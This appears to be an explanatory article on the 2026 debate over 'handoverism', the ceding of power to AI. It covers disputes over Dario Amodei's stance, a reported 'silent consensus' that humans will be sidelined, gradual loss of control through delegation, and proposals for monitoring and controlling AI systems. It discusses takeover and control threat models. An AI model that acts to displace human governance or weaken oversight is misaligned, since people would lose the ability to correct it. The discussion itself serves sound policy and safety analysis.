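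Observers disagree about whether to believe Dario Amodei's denial that he supports handing power to AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that his earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements reasonably suggest support for a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public remarks. Whatever he believes, it may be hard to keep delegating tasks to AI separate from letting it govern. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control by delegating one useful task after another, without ever voting to let AI govern.

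Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". He said that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The expectation could be self-fulfilling, because organisations that expect never to take authority back have little reason to train people or test alternatives, which will raise L.

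Opponents of a handover propose different ways to avoid one. In *AI*, an essay on the dispute, Parekh (2026) would rather have billions of AI systems working for eight billion people than one or two running everything. Each system would be easier to replace, unless most were copies of the same few models. Mowshowitz describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by monitoring AI systems and using trustworthy ones to stay ahead of the others. His plan would require a limit on the speed of AI progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce.

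Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to get reports on how much AI companies have automated their own work. The reports would show where people had stopped doing the work, though they would not measure L directly. Mowshowitz thinks that every plan for keeping control of superintelligent AI is either unstable or worse than a handover, and that the only better course is not to build it. If nobody built it, companies would still have to decide when to revoke the less capable systems they already use.
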